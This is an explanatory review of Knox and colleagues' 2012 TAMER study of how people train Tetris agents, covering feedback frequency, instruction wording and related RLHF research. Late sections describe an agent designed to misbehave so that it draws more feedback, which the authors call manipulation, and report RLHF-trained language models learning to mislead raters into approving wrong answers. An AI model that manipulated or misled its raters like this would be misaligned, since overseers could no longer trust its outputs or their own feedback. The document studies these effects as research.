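# "How Humans Teach Agents": Knox, Stone and colleagues' study of human trainers

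## The question, the learning agent and the measurements

*How Humans Teach Agents* (2012), by Knox, Glass and colleagues, is a study of how people train a computer program by reward and punishment. The program, called a learning agent, observes a situation, takes an action and adjusts its later choices according to feedback from the trainer, a person who watches it. The researchers wanted to know how a trainer's feedback changes with the trainer's beliefs about the task and with the agent's behavior. They ran one experiment on each question, and in both measured how often trainers gave feedback and how well the agent performed as a result.

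W. Bradley Knox, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Texas at Austin, and Peter Stone, a professor there, are computer scientists. The other three authors, Brian Glass, Bradley Love and W. Todd Maddox, are psychologists. Research assistants in Maddox's laboratory helped gather the data, and the trainers were undergraduates at the university. Both experiments are also part of Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, which otherwise deals mainly with algorithms.

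Psychologists had long studied how people and animals learn from reward and punishment, and animal trainers had written manuals on how people should teach with them. Knox and colleagues found much less on how people actually do it, apart from an earlier study by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal. This gap is a problem for engineers because a programmed source of feedback responds after every action according to a fixed rule, while a person may lose interest or decide that the learner is good enough and stop.

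The agent in the experiments uses TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method Knox and Stone had introduced four years earlier. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER among the first approaches similar to modern RLHF, the family of methods that train AI models on people's ratings or comparisons.

### How a TAMER agent learns

It helps to begin with ordinary reinforcement learning, which TAMER resembles and departs from. There, a programmed function returns a number, the reward, after each action. The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

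$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. If Tetris gives one point for each completed line, most moves earn nothing, and the move that completes a line receives a point that earlier moves helped to earn. The agent has to learn which of those moves deserve the credit, and this can take a great many games.

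Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, reasoned that a human trainer's feedback already includes her forecast of an action's consequences. If she sees a piece land badly, she knows that it will cause trouble later and can punish the move at once. The number she sends is delayed only by the time she needs to judge the move and press a key. The agent can therefore attach it to the action it has just taken and treat it as a label for how much that action was worth to her in that situation.

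Learning from labeled examples is a simpler problem, known as supervised learning. The method assumes that the trainer carries some function H(s,a) in her head, which assigns a value to each action a in each situation s. From her key presses the agent builds an estimate of that function, the reward model Ĥ(s,a). It then takes the greedy action, the one with the highest predicted human reward:

$$a = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$$

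The agent does not sum future rewards, so in reinforcement learning terms its discount factor, γ, is zero. A supplement to Knox and Stone (2009), *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, explains how to convert a standard reinforcement learner to work this way. The programmer sets γ to 0, makes the agent always choose greedily, and replaces the programmed reward with the trainer's signal. The programmer also has the agent skip the update when the signal is zero, removes the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier actions, and considers a smaller learning step.

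With a programmed reward of one point per line, a discount factor of zero would produce a terrible Tetris player, because only lines completed by the current piece would count. TAMER can use a discount factor of zero because it relies on the trainer to foresee the later effects of each move. Knox and colleagues compare human reward to a noisy, slightly late sample of the return. They concede that the trainer's forecast depends on how well she understands the task and on what she expects the agent to do next, and she may be wrong about either. The psychology of trainers matters so much for TAMER because the agent is trying to learn the trainer's own reward function, so whatever changes her judgments also changes the labels.

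Knox and Stone require only that the model rank the actions as the trainer would, since the agent then makes the same choices as it would if the model predicted her numbers exactly. With few examples and small learning steps, the predictions may never reach the values she sends. In principle, a trainer who gives little reward and one who gives a lot could end up with identical agents.

An agent that always takes the greedy action can still try new ones. In practice, a trainer who dislikes an action keeps punishing it until its predicted value falls below that of an alternative, and the agent switches. This fails when the trainer does not know about a good action, because she has no reason to steer the agent toward it. All TAMER agents before 2012 chose greedily, but the second experiment deliberately departs from this.

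In Knox and Stone's earlier work, nine people used TAMER to train Tetris agents after two practice runs, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that the same researchers ran reached about 30 after hundreds of games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games to do so. TAMER agents therefore learned quickly but stopped improving at a low level. Knox and Stone suspected that this limit came from the way the model updates itself, or from a model too simple to represent what the trainer wanted. If they were right, extra feedback would do little for an agent already close to its limit.

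### One placement, from key press to update

Tetris pieces, each made of four blocks, fall one at a time onto a board ten columns wide. When a row is filled, it disappears and everything above it moves down. The game ends when the stack leaves no room for the next piece. The version in the experiments has no points or levels of increasing speed, and the aim is to clear as many rows as possible.

In each action, the agent chooses the final position of a piece, so it does not have to learn the individual shifts and rotations that bring the piece there. To compare placements, the 2012 agent described each one's effect on the board with 46 numerical features. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, list the features of a TAMER agent that also used 46. Twenty-three are measurements of the board: the ten column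 heights, the nine differences between neighboring columns, the greatest height, the number of holes, and the total and maximum depth of the wells. The other 23 are the squares of these. The model's input is the change in each feature from before the placement to after it, once any full rows have been cleared.

The model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results. A weight on the squared height lets it treat the same two added blocks as more serious near the top of the board than near the bottom. Raising a column from 3 blocks to 5 changes the squared height by 16, while raising one from 13 to 15 changes it by 56.

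The trainer has one key for reward and one for punishment. Repeated presses strengthen the signal, so each placement receives a whole number from −4 to 4. Any feedback given while a piece is falling applies to the previous piece. In faster tasks, the agent has to estimate which of several recent actions a key press refers to. Tetris at this pace avoids that problem, which makes it a good choice for studying trainers.

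Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new piece appears. The agent works out the resulting board for every legal placement, and the best of them has a predicted human reward of +0.5. It happens to leave a hole, an empty cell with a block above it. The agent puts the piece there. While the next piece falls, the trainer notices the hole and presses the punishment key twice, which sends −2. The error is the actual reward minus the prediction, −2 − 0.5 = −2.5. The agent now adjusts every weight by the same rule:

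$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha \times \text{error} \times \Delta f_i$$

Here Δf_i is the change in feature i and α is the size of the learning step. If α is 0.01 and a placement adds one hole, the weight on holes falls by 0.025. The model then predicts slightly less reward for any placement that makes a hole, including on boards the trainer has never seen.

The update, however, applies the punishment to every feature that changed, so a trainer who objected only to the hole also shifts the weights on column height. The agent needs many labels to work out which features matter to the trainer. By the time the trainer reacts to one piece, the agent has also already decided where to put the next, so Knox and Stone point out that it can repeat a mistake once before the first punishment takes effect.

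If the trainer presses neither key, nothing changes. The algorithm does not treat silence as a neutral grade, since a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or walked away satisfied. So how much feedback the agent has to learn from depends on how often the trainer responds.

### What the researchers measured

Feedback frequency is the share of placements to which the trainer gave any reward or punishment. Knox and colleagues calculated it in blocks of 80 time steps, which in this task means 80 placements. Counting placements makes sense because games vary so much in length. A poor agent may lose several games in the time a good one takes to play one. The measure doesn't include the strength of feedback, so one press counts the same as four. It also doesn't measure the quality of feedback, so a trainer who rewarded every placement, however bad, would score 100%.

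The researchers measured the quality of the training by the agent's learned performance. After each block, they froze a copy of the reward model and had it play 20 games without a trainer or further learning. The score was the average number of lines cleared per game. The first experiment ran for nine blocks, so each trainer produced nine frozen agents and 180 test games.

Scores from the training session would have been easier to collect but harder to interpret, because an agent changes from one piece to the next during training, and some agents in the second experiment made moves, by design, that their models rated as poor. In the tests, every agent played greedily, whatever it had done during training. Using 20 games also reduces the effect of luck, which is large in Tetris because the pieces come in random order. In the earlier study with nine trainers, a single game of 809 lines noticeably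 raised the whole group's average.

### Programs in place of human actors

Knox and colleagues also had in mind researchers who study human behavior and have no particular interest in learning agents. Experiments on social interaction are difficult because each person's behavior affects the other's. *Studying social interactions through immersive virtual environment technology*, a review, gives the example that people smile more at a partner who smiles a lot. To learn something about one person, the experimenter has to control the other, usually by using an actor who follows instructions.

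A program can follow instructions more consistently than a human pupil, and without effort. A pupil who had to misbehave on a schedule would be attending to the schedule and would probably learn less as a result. Knox and colleagues add that a program can record everything that happens inside it. Their measure of learned performance relies on this, because it requires freezing the learner at a given point and testing it repeatedly without further learning. A child tested 20 times after doing 80 sums would learn from the tests. They also call a randomized trial with real children as the misbehaving actors "an untenable proposition".

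People probably act less naturally with robots than with other people, although interacting with an actor who follows a script isn't fully natural either. The evidence available in 2012 was thin. In one experiment reviewed in the paper, each subject watched and rated two videos, one of a human assistant and one of a robot assistant. Chinese and American subjects differed in the same way for both assistants, but the effect of prompting subjects to see the assistant as one of their own group was not the same for both. Across the studies reviewed, the human and robot versions tended to differ in whether an effect was statistically significant, and seldom in its direction.

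Much more research has appeared since, but the matter remains unsettled. Rubo and Neumann (2025), in *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?*, cite many similarities, but also findings that people behave more selfishly toward machines. They criticize the use of false cover stories. In 19 of the 20 studies in a recent meta-analysis, experimenters told participants that a person was controlling a character that was in fact run by a computer. This criticism doesn't apply to the 2012 study, whose trainers knew that the player was a program. Their other criticism does apply, which is that many supposedly social measures also pick up general reactions such as frustration. When someone presses keys more often as a Tetris program plays badly, feedback frequency can't show whether that person is acting as a teacher or is just annoyed with a faulty machine.

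This matters a good deal to anyone who wants to draw conclusions about classrooms, but hardly matters to designers of learning agents, because they are interested in how a person trains a program.

Social scientists have applied the general idea using language models. Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, recommend using AI agents as "highly controlled" confederates (psychologists' term for actors who work for the experimenter). Garvey and Blanchard (2025), in *Generative AI as a Research Confederate*, offer a toolkit that sets a chatbot's behavior, assigns conditions at random and stores the transcripts.

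Unlike a scripted confederate, the Tetris agent learns from the subject during the session, which complicates the argument for control. Two trainers in the same condition start with identical agents, but after a few dozen pieces the agents play differently, partly because of how each was trained. The experimenters control the rule that produces the agent's behavior but not the behavior itself, so some of the dependence between partners that they hoped to remove returns. The second experiment includes a comparison group designed to address one form of this dependence.

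## What trainers are told: teaching compared with critiquing

In the first experiment, the critique experiment, everyone trained the same kind of agent and only the explanation differed. The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. They told one group of 27 that the agent was learning from their feedback, and told the other group of 30 to critique a recording of an agent learning. There was no such recording, and the critics' key presses also trained an agent. These counts exclude two people who gave no feedback and two critics who stopped before the 720th placement.

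Knox and colleagues disagreed about what would happen. The leading prediction was that teachers would give much less feedback once the agent seemed to play reasonably well, and that the agent would learn less as a result. The rival prediction was that people who knew they were teaching would pay closer attention, give more feedback and train better agents. If the critics trained better agents, designers would get the most out of TAMER by tricking people into thinking they were not training anything.

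Neither prediction held. The groups did not differ significantly in feedback frequency (p > 0.60) or in learned performance (p > 0.33), and no significant difference emerged as training went on.

### What the Bayes factors add

A result like this is weak evidence that two groups are alike. The p-value shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. A high value can mean that the groups really are similar, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect a difference. To tell these apart, Knox and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

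$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no difference})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{some difference})}$$

The Bayes factors were 4.67 for feedback frequency over the whole session and 4.28 for performance after the last block. For both measures, the data were more than four times as probable if the trainer's role made no difference as if it made some. By convention, a value above 3 counts as substantial evidence.

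"Some difference" is too vague to predict anything until someone states how large the difference might be. The JZS Bayes factor used here assigns probabilities to possible differences using a bell-shaped curve with long tails. Knox and colleagues set the scale parameter, which controls the curve's width, to the recommended default of 1. At that setting, half of the probability goes to differences of more than one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people within a group vary. That is a lot to expect from a change in instructions, and a hypothesis that gives so much weight to large differences gets little support when the observed difference is small.

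The choice of scale affects how strongly the result can support "no difference". For groups of 27 and 30, exactly equal averages would give a Bayes factor of about 5.0 at a scale of 1, so 4.67 and 4.28 are close to the strongest support for "no difference" this experiment could have produced. At a scale of 0.5, which puts more of the probability on modest effects, equal averages would give only about 2.9, just short of the conventional threshold. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is roughly half a standard deviation in either direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of the trainer's role, but provides little evidence for or against a modest one.

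Knox and colleagues also describe "no difference" as more than four times more probable than the alternatives. That follows only if the reader thought the two equally likely beforehand. A reader who initially favored a difference by three to one, as some of the researchers might have, would end up about 59% confident that there was no difference in performance.

The paper leaves open whether people gave much the same feedback in both roles, or gave different feedback and TAMER produced equally good agents anyway. The frequency results favor the first explanation, but they only cover how much feedback people gave. Critics might have punished harder or cared about different mistakes. TAMER could still work well despite some changes like these, because it only needs to rank actions correctly. Knox and colleagues also do not report checking whether the critics believed the story about the recording.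 Any who noticed that punished moves became rarer may have guessed the truth, which would have made the two groups more alike.

Under the heading "Honesty is still the best policy", the researchers conclude that telling trainers the truth maximizes both the agent's performance and respect for the trainer. "Maximizes" is too strong for a finding of no difference. Their results give designers no evidence that deception helps, and good reason to doubt that it helps much. Their ethical objection to fooling trainers would stand even if deception helped a little.

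### When training an AI costs money

Later experiments found that people do change their behavior when they know that an AI is learning from them. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, of Washington University in St. Louis, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. A player interested only in money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

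Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had each participant respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half supposedly from an AI and half supposedly from a person. They told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and put a webcam icon on the screen as a reminder. The other 103 were told nothing about training. Those training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers, meaning $3 or less (p = 0.01), while the groups treated fair offers alike. Participants received only 5% of what they won in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents.

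People might have rejected unfair offers only to get better ones for themselves later. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told 107 participants that only other people would face the AI. These participants rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 who expected to face it themselves, and both groups rejected more than the 101 controls. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, the pattern also held when researchers told participants that nobody in the study would face the AI.

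*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) is the fullest report, covering five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each. The shift toward rejecting unfair offers appeared in all five. It also persisted when people who had trained the AI returned to play again, knowing that their choices would not train an AI this time. The researchers interpret this as a habit.

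Participants may not have been altruistically teaching machines to be fair. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a university report on the experiments, Kool points out that they "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The mention of training might just have brought out an existing urge to reject bad offers. Three later experiments support him. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, including their own in some cases. Participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them was the profitable strategy, since it earned money immediately and would teach the AI to accept low offers later.

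Knowing about the training may not be enough to change how people behave. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, tested consent notices of the kind that privacy rules increasingly require. Most participants agreed to let an AI learn from their choices, and most did not read the information offered. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who did not know about any training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed notice had the same effect as a brief one. But reading may not explain the difference, because participants chose whether to read, and those who did may differ in other ways, including how they feel about unfair offers.

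Knowing about the training most likely mattered in the ultimatum game and not in Tetris because the comparison groups were doing different things. The ultimatum controls were playing for themselves, so learning about the training gave each choice a second purpose. The Tetris critics were already judging somebody else's moves, so learning that the agent would use their judgments would have added little to the job. A Tetris trainer would also have little reason to want different play from the agent than a critic would, since both want full rows. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, someone who would accept $2 for herself may still dislike the idea of an AI that makes such offers to people.

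Sample size may also explain some of the contrast. The test statistic in the first ultimatum experiment corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. With 27 and 30 people, Knox and colleagues would have missed an effect of that size about three times in four.

### The wording of the request

The Tetris instructions may have limited how much the trainers' role could affect their feedback. In the critique experiment, the instructions read "If it has made a [good/bad] move, press ...", which applies to nearly every placement. A teacher who stopped giving feedback because the agent was playing well would have been ignoring the instructions, and both groups gave feedback frequently.

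For the second experiment, the team changed the wording to "If you feel it is necessary to [reward/punish] it, press ...". They wanted a lower baseline frequency of feedback and more freedom for trainers to set their own pace, so that differences between conditions could show. Trainers did give feedback less often. The fairest comparison is between the teaching group in the first experiment and the group in the second whose agents always took the greedy action, since both groups knew they were teaching and used the same algorithm.

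But these people took part in separate experiments and were not randomly assigned to a wording, so some other difference between the two samples could explain part of the drop. The new wording also changed two things at once, replacing good and bad moves with reward and punishment and letting trainers give feedback when they felt it was needed. Knox and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of teachers and critics under the looser wording, where the predicted slackening would have been more likely to appear.

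In 2015, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested instructions more directly in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. They asked 26 volunteers to judge videos of Pac-Man, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the feedback could not come from differences in the agent's actions.

The feedback then went to a policy-shaping algorithm, an ordinary reinforcement learner that also uses each key press as evidence about whether a move was right. The researchers assumed a teacher is correct 70% of the time. One approval therefore gives a move a 70% chance of being good, and two raise it to about 84%. The learner multiplies this estimate by its own preference for the move.

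The volunteers stayed silent on about 30% of moves. After a first round with open-ended instructions, the researchers told 13 of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged mirror images of the earlier videos, so they assessed the same moves without recognizing them. The table gives the learner's average score over 1,000 games on each of two boards.

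| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, which had only one winning strategy and penalized moves from other winning strategies. On the second board, telling people that silence would count as approval cut their gain over no feedback from 59 points to 17. The other instruction made hardly any difference. The published margins of error for the human groups are about 6 points or less, but they come from running the learner 30 times on each person's feedback, so they make the result look more certain than 13 people per group can justify.

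Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the algorithm treated silence, which TAMER ignores. Counting silence as approval worked best, even with feedback from people who had been told it would mean disapproval. People may naturally stay silent when satisfied, whatever they are told. Another possible reason, according to the researchers, is that the moves in the videos were better than random ones, so a learner would benefit from approving of all of them. In a test without human feedback, marking every move "good" did better than marking every move "bad". Counting silence as approval could do harm in a task where the learner mostly fails.

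Knox and Stone returned to the wording of requests in work on RLHF, where people usually compare two pieces of behavior and say which they prefer. To learn from these answers, the algorithm needs a preference model, an assumption about how people turn what they want into a choice. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose more as the model assumes, rather than changing the model.

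In their task, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose one path takes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, scoring −2, while another takes three moves straight toward the goal, scoring −3. A person who follows the partial return model, which adds up the points within each path, prefers the first. A person who follows the regret model, which measures how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions, prefers the second, because the detour will lose five points overall. An algorithm that assumes one model will misinterpret the choices of a person who follows the other. All the subjects learned the scoring rules beforehand, so the researchers could change how people compared paths without changing what they were supposed to value.

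In the first of three studies, the researchers showed 39 people each path's partial return and 43 people its regret, without telling them to use it. Both groups' choices fit the model based on the quantity they saw better than the choices of 42 controls did (p < 0.01). This was a proof of concept, since nobody can display these numbers when the reward function is unknown. In the second study, the researchers taught people to calculate one quantity or the other, with ten people per group, and both groups' choices again shifted toward the matching model. Training in regret helped the algorithm learn a better reward function, but training in partial return made its results worse, even though people's choices agreed more closely with the model. When the researchers repeated the training and then switched to an unfamiliar game, only the partial return group's choices still shifted. The researchers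 suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out.

The third study changed only the question, with nine people per group. Controls saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly toward partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly toward regret, but not significantly. The controls were already close to the regret model in some of these experiments, which left less room for improvement. The significance tests compare individual judgments, up to 50 from each person, so a few unusual people could strongly influence the results.

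In a follow-up, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision can turn out badly. They asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to direct attention to where each path ended up. The question moved choices significantly toward the regret model, but not significantly toward the model the researchers had in mind.

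## An agent that misbehaves when feedback drops

An agent's behavior, like the instructions trainers receive, can change how people give feedback. In their second experiment, on feedback frequency, Knox and colleagues gave some trainers an agent that played worse when they gave less feedback. They hoped the bad moves would prompt these trainers to give more, so that the agent would have more to learn from.

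All the trainers knew they were teaching, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The 19 people in the Greedy group trained an ordinary TAMER agent, which always took the action its reward model rated highest. The 30 people in the Reactive Non-greedy group trained an agent that misbehaved more as their recent feedback became less frequent. It misbehaved by choosing an action that the model rated lower than the best one. The model can be wrong, so a misbehaving agent sometimes makes a good move.

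The remaining 30 people formed the yoked control group, Yoked Non-greedy. Each was paired with a trainer in the Reactive group, whose feedback frequency at the same point in training determined when the Yoked trainer's agent misbehaved. If the Reactive trainer stopped pressing keys at the 200th piece, the Yoked agent began to misbehave around the 200th piece too, however much feedback its own trainer gave. Comparing Yoked with Greedy trainers tests whether people give more feedback to any agent that plays badly. Comparing Reactive with Yoked trainers tests whether it also matters that the bad moves follow a drop in the trainer's own feedback.

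### From a missed key press to a bad move

The agent keeps two running totals, a and b, which start at zero. After each placement it updates them:

$$a \leftarrow 0.2a + f, \qquad b \leftarrow 0.2b + 1, \qquad \text{frequency} = \frac{a}{b}$$

Here f is 1 if the trainer gave feedback and 0 if she did not. In effect, a is the number of placements that received feedback and b is the number of all placements, with the weight of older placements shrinking quickly.

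If a trainer responds to every piece, a and b stay equal, soon settling at 1.25, and the frequency is 1. If she then misses a piece, a falls to 0.25 while b stays at 1.25, so the frequency drops to 0.2. A second miss in a row lowers it to 0.04, and a response to the next piece raises it to about 0.81.

The latest placement therefore makes up 80% of the value. If a trainer responds to every other piece, the agent's estimate swings between about 83% and 17% and never settles near her true rate of 50%. Under this experiment's looser instructions, a trainer could also trigger misbehavior by staying silent when she was satisfied.

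The agent ranks the possible placements by predicted human reward and picks out five: the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down the list, the median and the worst. It then chooses one of the five at random, with odds that favor the better placements when feedback is frequent and shift toward the worse ones as feedback drops. An L-shaped piece can have 34 placements on a ten-column board, so the candidate a quarter of the way down may be only about the ninth-best move.

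### Results for all the trainers

Knox and colleagues expected Reactive trainers to give feedback most often, followed by Yoked and then Greedy trainers, and they expected learned performance to follow the same order. Across all 79 trainers, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. Greedy agents, which were expected to have the worst learned performance, did better than both Reactive agents (p = 0.015) and Yoked agents (p = 0.024). Reactive and Yoked agents did not differ significantly from each other.

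The agents that had misbehaved during training scored lower in the tests, when no agent was misbehaving, so they must have learned less about where to put the pieces.

The researchers did not calculate a Bayes factor this time, so the frequency result is not evidence that the groups gave feedback equally often. But this is the comparison that random assignment protects from confounding, and it does not show that misbehavior leads trainers to give more feedback.

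### Results for the successful trainers

The evidence for an increase in feedback comes from a smaller group of trainers. Knox and colleagues point out that a bad move looks like misbehavior only if the agent otherwise plays well. Early in training, and throughout the session if training fails, even the greedy action is usually poor, so the trainer sees no drop in quality.

They therefore repeated the analysis with only those trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines per game. This threshold fell in a wide gap between agents that had learned to play and those that had not. They also left out the first two blocks of training, when many of these agents were still below 10 lines. If one member of a yoked pair failed, they dropped both. This left 16 Greedy, 10 Reactive and 10 Yoked trainers.

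In this subset, Reactive trainers gave feedback more often than Greedy trainers, but only at p < 0.1, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. In a second test, the upper confidence bound for the Greedy group was 83% and the lower bound for the Reactive group was 82%, so the two ranges just overlapped. Knox and colleagues expected that more subjects would quickly strengthen this result. Reactive trainers also gave more feedback than Yoked trainers, but they report no significance test for that difference, which the yoked control was included to measure.

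More subjects would reduce the noise but would not remove the selection bias. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the agent's behavior then affected who succeeded, and the researchers kept only the successes. They kept 84% of the Greedy trainers but only a third of the others. Dropping whole pairs when either partner failed explains part of this gap. If partners' results were independent, keeping a third of the pairs would imply an individual success rate of about 58%, which is still well below 84%.

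People who succeeded with a misbehaving agent may have been unusually diligent from the start. Counting only successful trainers would especially tend to exclude Reactive trainers who gave little feedback, because their silence made their agents misbehave, and misbehavior seems to have impaired learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that however the agent behaves, half the people in every group respond to 90% of placements and half to 60%. If both kinds of trainer succeed equally often with a Greedy agent, the successful ones average 75%. If 80% of the frequent responders succeed with a Reactive agent but only 40% of the others do, the successful ones average 80%. The Reactive group would then seem to give more feedback, even though misbehavior had not changed anyone's habits.

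Knox and colleagues recognize that selecting trainers by performance biases the performance results, so they use the full sample for those. They consider the selection justified for feedback frequency, but it biases those results too if people who respond more are more likely to succeed. A better design would have everyone train a greedy agent until it cleared 10 lines per game and only then assign people to groups at random, so that every trainer had a competent agent before any misbehavior began.

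### From Tetris to the classroom

Earlier research had found that children who often misbehave get more attention from teachers. This research was mostly correlational, and when researchers considered a cause, they often supposed that the attention led to the misbehavior. Knox and colleagues write that their agents let them establish "the first causal connection between misbehavior and teacher attention".

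The study did not establish that misbehavior attracts trainers' attention. The randomized comparison showed no significant effect. Another comparison suggests an effect, but it falls short of significance and is no longer randomized. The idea remains plausible, and a program that misbehaves on command is still a good way to test it.

Later papers cite the increase in feedback without saying that it appeared only among the successful trainers. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013), which Knox co-wrote, describes the agents as drawing more feedback overall but performing worse. Li and colleagues' 2015 article says much the same, as does *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), a study of museum visitors. These summaries combine results from two samples, since the drop in performance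 was significant only in the full sample of trainers.

### Why the misbehaving agents learned less

Knox and colleagues ask why extra feedback did not produce better agents. It is doubtful that trainers gave extra feedback, so it makes more sense to ask why misbehaving agents learned less, which is the firmer result. Knox and colleagues offer two explanations.

One explanation is that the agents learned from less useful examples. A greedy agent gets feedback on the moves it considers best, which helps it choose among them. A misbehaving agent gets much of its feedback on mediocre and terrible moves, and learning to tell those apart does little to help a player that only chooses the move it ranks highest. It could even do harm, because the reward model is linear and adjusting its weights to fit terrible moves can make it less accurate for good ones.

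The other explanation is that the feedback got worse. A trainer who sees a well-taught agent suddenly ruin the board may become frustrated or decide that her training has failed, and so judge later moves less carefully.

The researchers proposed a test to separate these explanations. They would keep the placements that received feedback, replace every trainer's labels with labels from one fixed function, and train the agents again. If the Greedy agents still did better, the difference would have to come from the placements. If their advantage disappeared, it probably came from the quality of the human feedback.

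### Acting to influence the trainer

Researchers usually divide a learning agent's actions into exploitation and exploration. An agent exploits when it takes the action it currently rates highest, called the greedy action, and explores when it tries something else to find out whether that is better. In practice, many researchers call every non-greedy action exploration.

Knox and colleagues argue that exploration and exploitation are not enough to categorize an agent's moves when a person is doing the teaching. The Reactive agent's bad moves are not exploitation, because the agent rates another move higher. Their purpose is to make the trainer respond more often, and the information they produce about unfamiliar moves is incidental. A move that the agent already knows is bad could serve this purpose without teaching it anything new about that move.

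The designers chose this purpose, however. The Tetris agent followed a fixed rule and made no predictions about its trainer's attention. A more sophisticated agent might predict how its moves affect the trainer and include her future feedback in each move's value. If a bad move then had the highest value, choosing it would be ordinary exploitation. Knox and colleagues therefore limit their argument to agents that cannot model the trainer as part of an action's value. TAMER is such an agent because it ignores future reward and models only the Tetris board. The weak frequency results don't undermine the argument, which requires only that a designer could have a reason other than exploration to make an agent act non-greedily.

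Knox, Stone and colleagues describe the Reactive agent's behavior as manipulation and suggest, more speculatively, that it might be a form of communication or a punishment for inattention. They also warn that an agent able to manipulate its trainer "should not necessarily use that power". They are concerned about the human effort required, and one remedy they mention is an agent that calls on the trainer only when it lacks confidence in its decisions.

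### Showing trainers how the agent is doing

A year later, Li and colleagues tried to hold trainers' attention by showing them information about the agent. They recruited people online and let them train a Tetris agent as much as they liked for a week. For 19 people, a bar graph above the board showed how uncertain the agent was about each placement. For another 16, it showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. A control group of 16 saw no graph.

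Both graphs significantly increased feedback. Trainers who saw past performance pressed the feedback keys 165% more than the control group, and those who saw uncertainty pressed them 390% more. The final agents cleared an average of 1,242 lines per game in the performance group, 927 in the control group and 645 in the uncertainty group. The abstract says that performance information improved the agents, but neither group's agents differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.27 for performance, 0.24 for uncertainty). The study is good evidence that a display can change how much feedback people give, but only suggestive evidence that it affects what agents learn.

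The poor result for the uncertainty graph is worth taking seriously because trainers could lower the bar on the graph with any key press, whether or not it reflected a real judgment of the move. This was possible because the agent counted as uncertain when the current board was unlike any that had already received feedback.

In their 2015 article, Li and colleagues simulated trainers who pressed keys just to bring the bar down. They took the control group's records and added a random reward or punishment at some of the points where trainers had given no feedback. When they did this 25% of the time, the retrained agents came close to the real uncertainty group in average uncertainty and final performance, but a rate of 50% matched the uncertainty levels better after the first 400 placements. The simulation shows that careless key presses could explain the poor performance, but it doesn't show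 that people made them. Something similar could have happened in 2012 if trainers pressed keys to stop an agent from misbehaving.

### Language models that learn to influence their raters

Knox and colleagues programmed the Tetris agent to misbehave, and it could not learn to do so more or less often. A language model can learn to influence people without anyone programming it to, because training on ratings reinforces whatever behavior earns good ones. Another difference is that the Tetris designers wanted more feedback of any kind, including punishment, whereas training on ratings reinforces a language model's behavior only when the ratings are favorable.

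The evidence from real raters is disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers under time limits. After RLHF, people approved more answers even though the models were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original paper's code. They found that, for the reading questions, the reward model was never given the story and the language model was usually given too little of it to work out the answer, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way to earn reward. In the one setup they reran, with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy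 from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already caused problems in products trained on user feedback.

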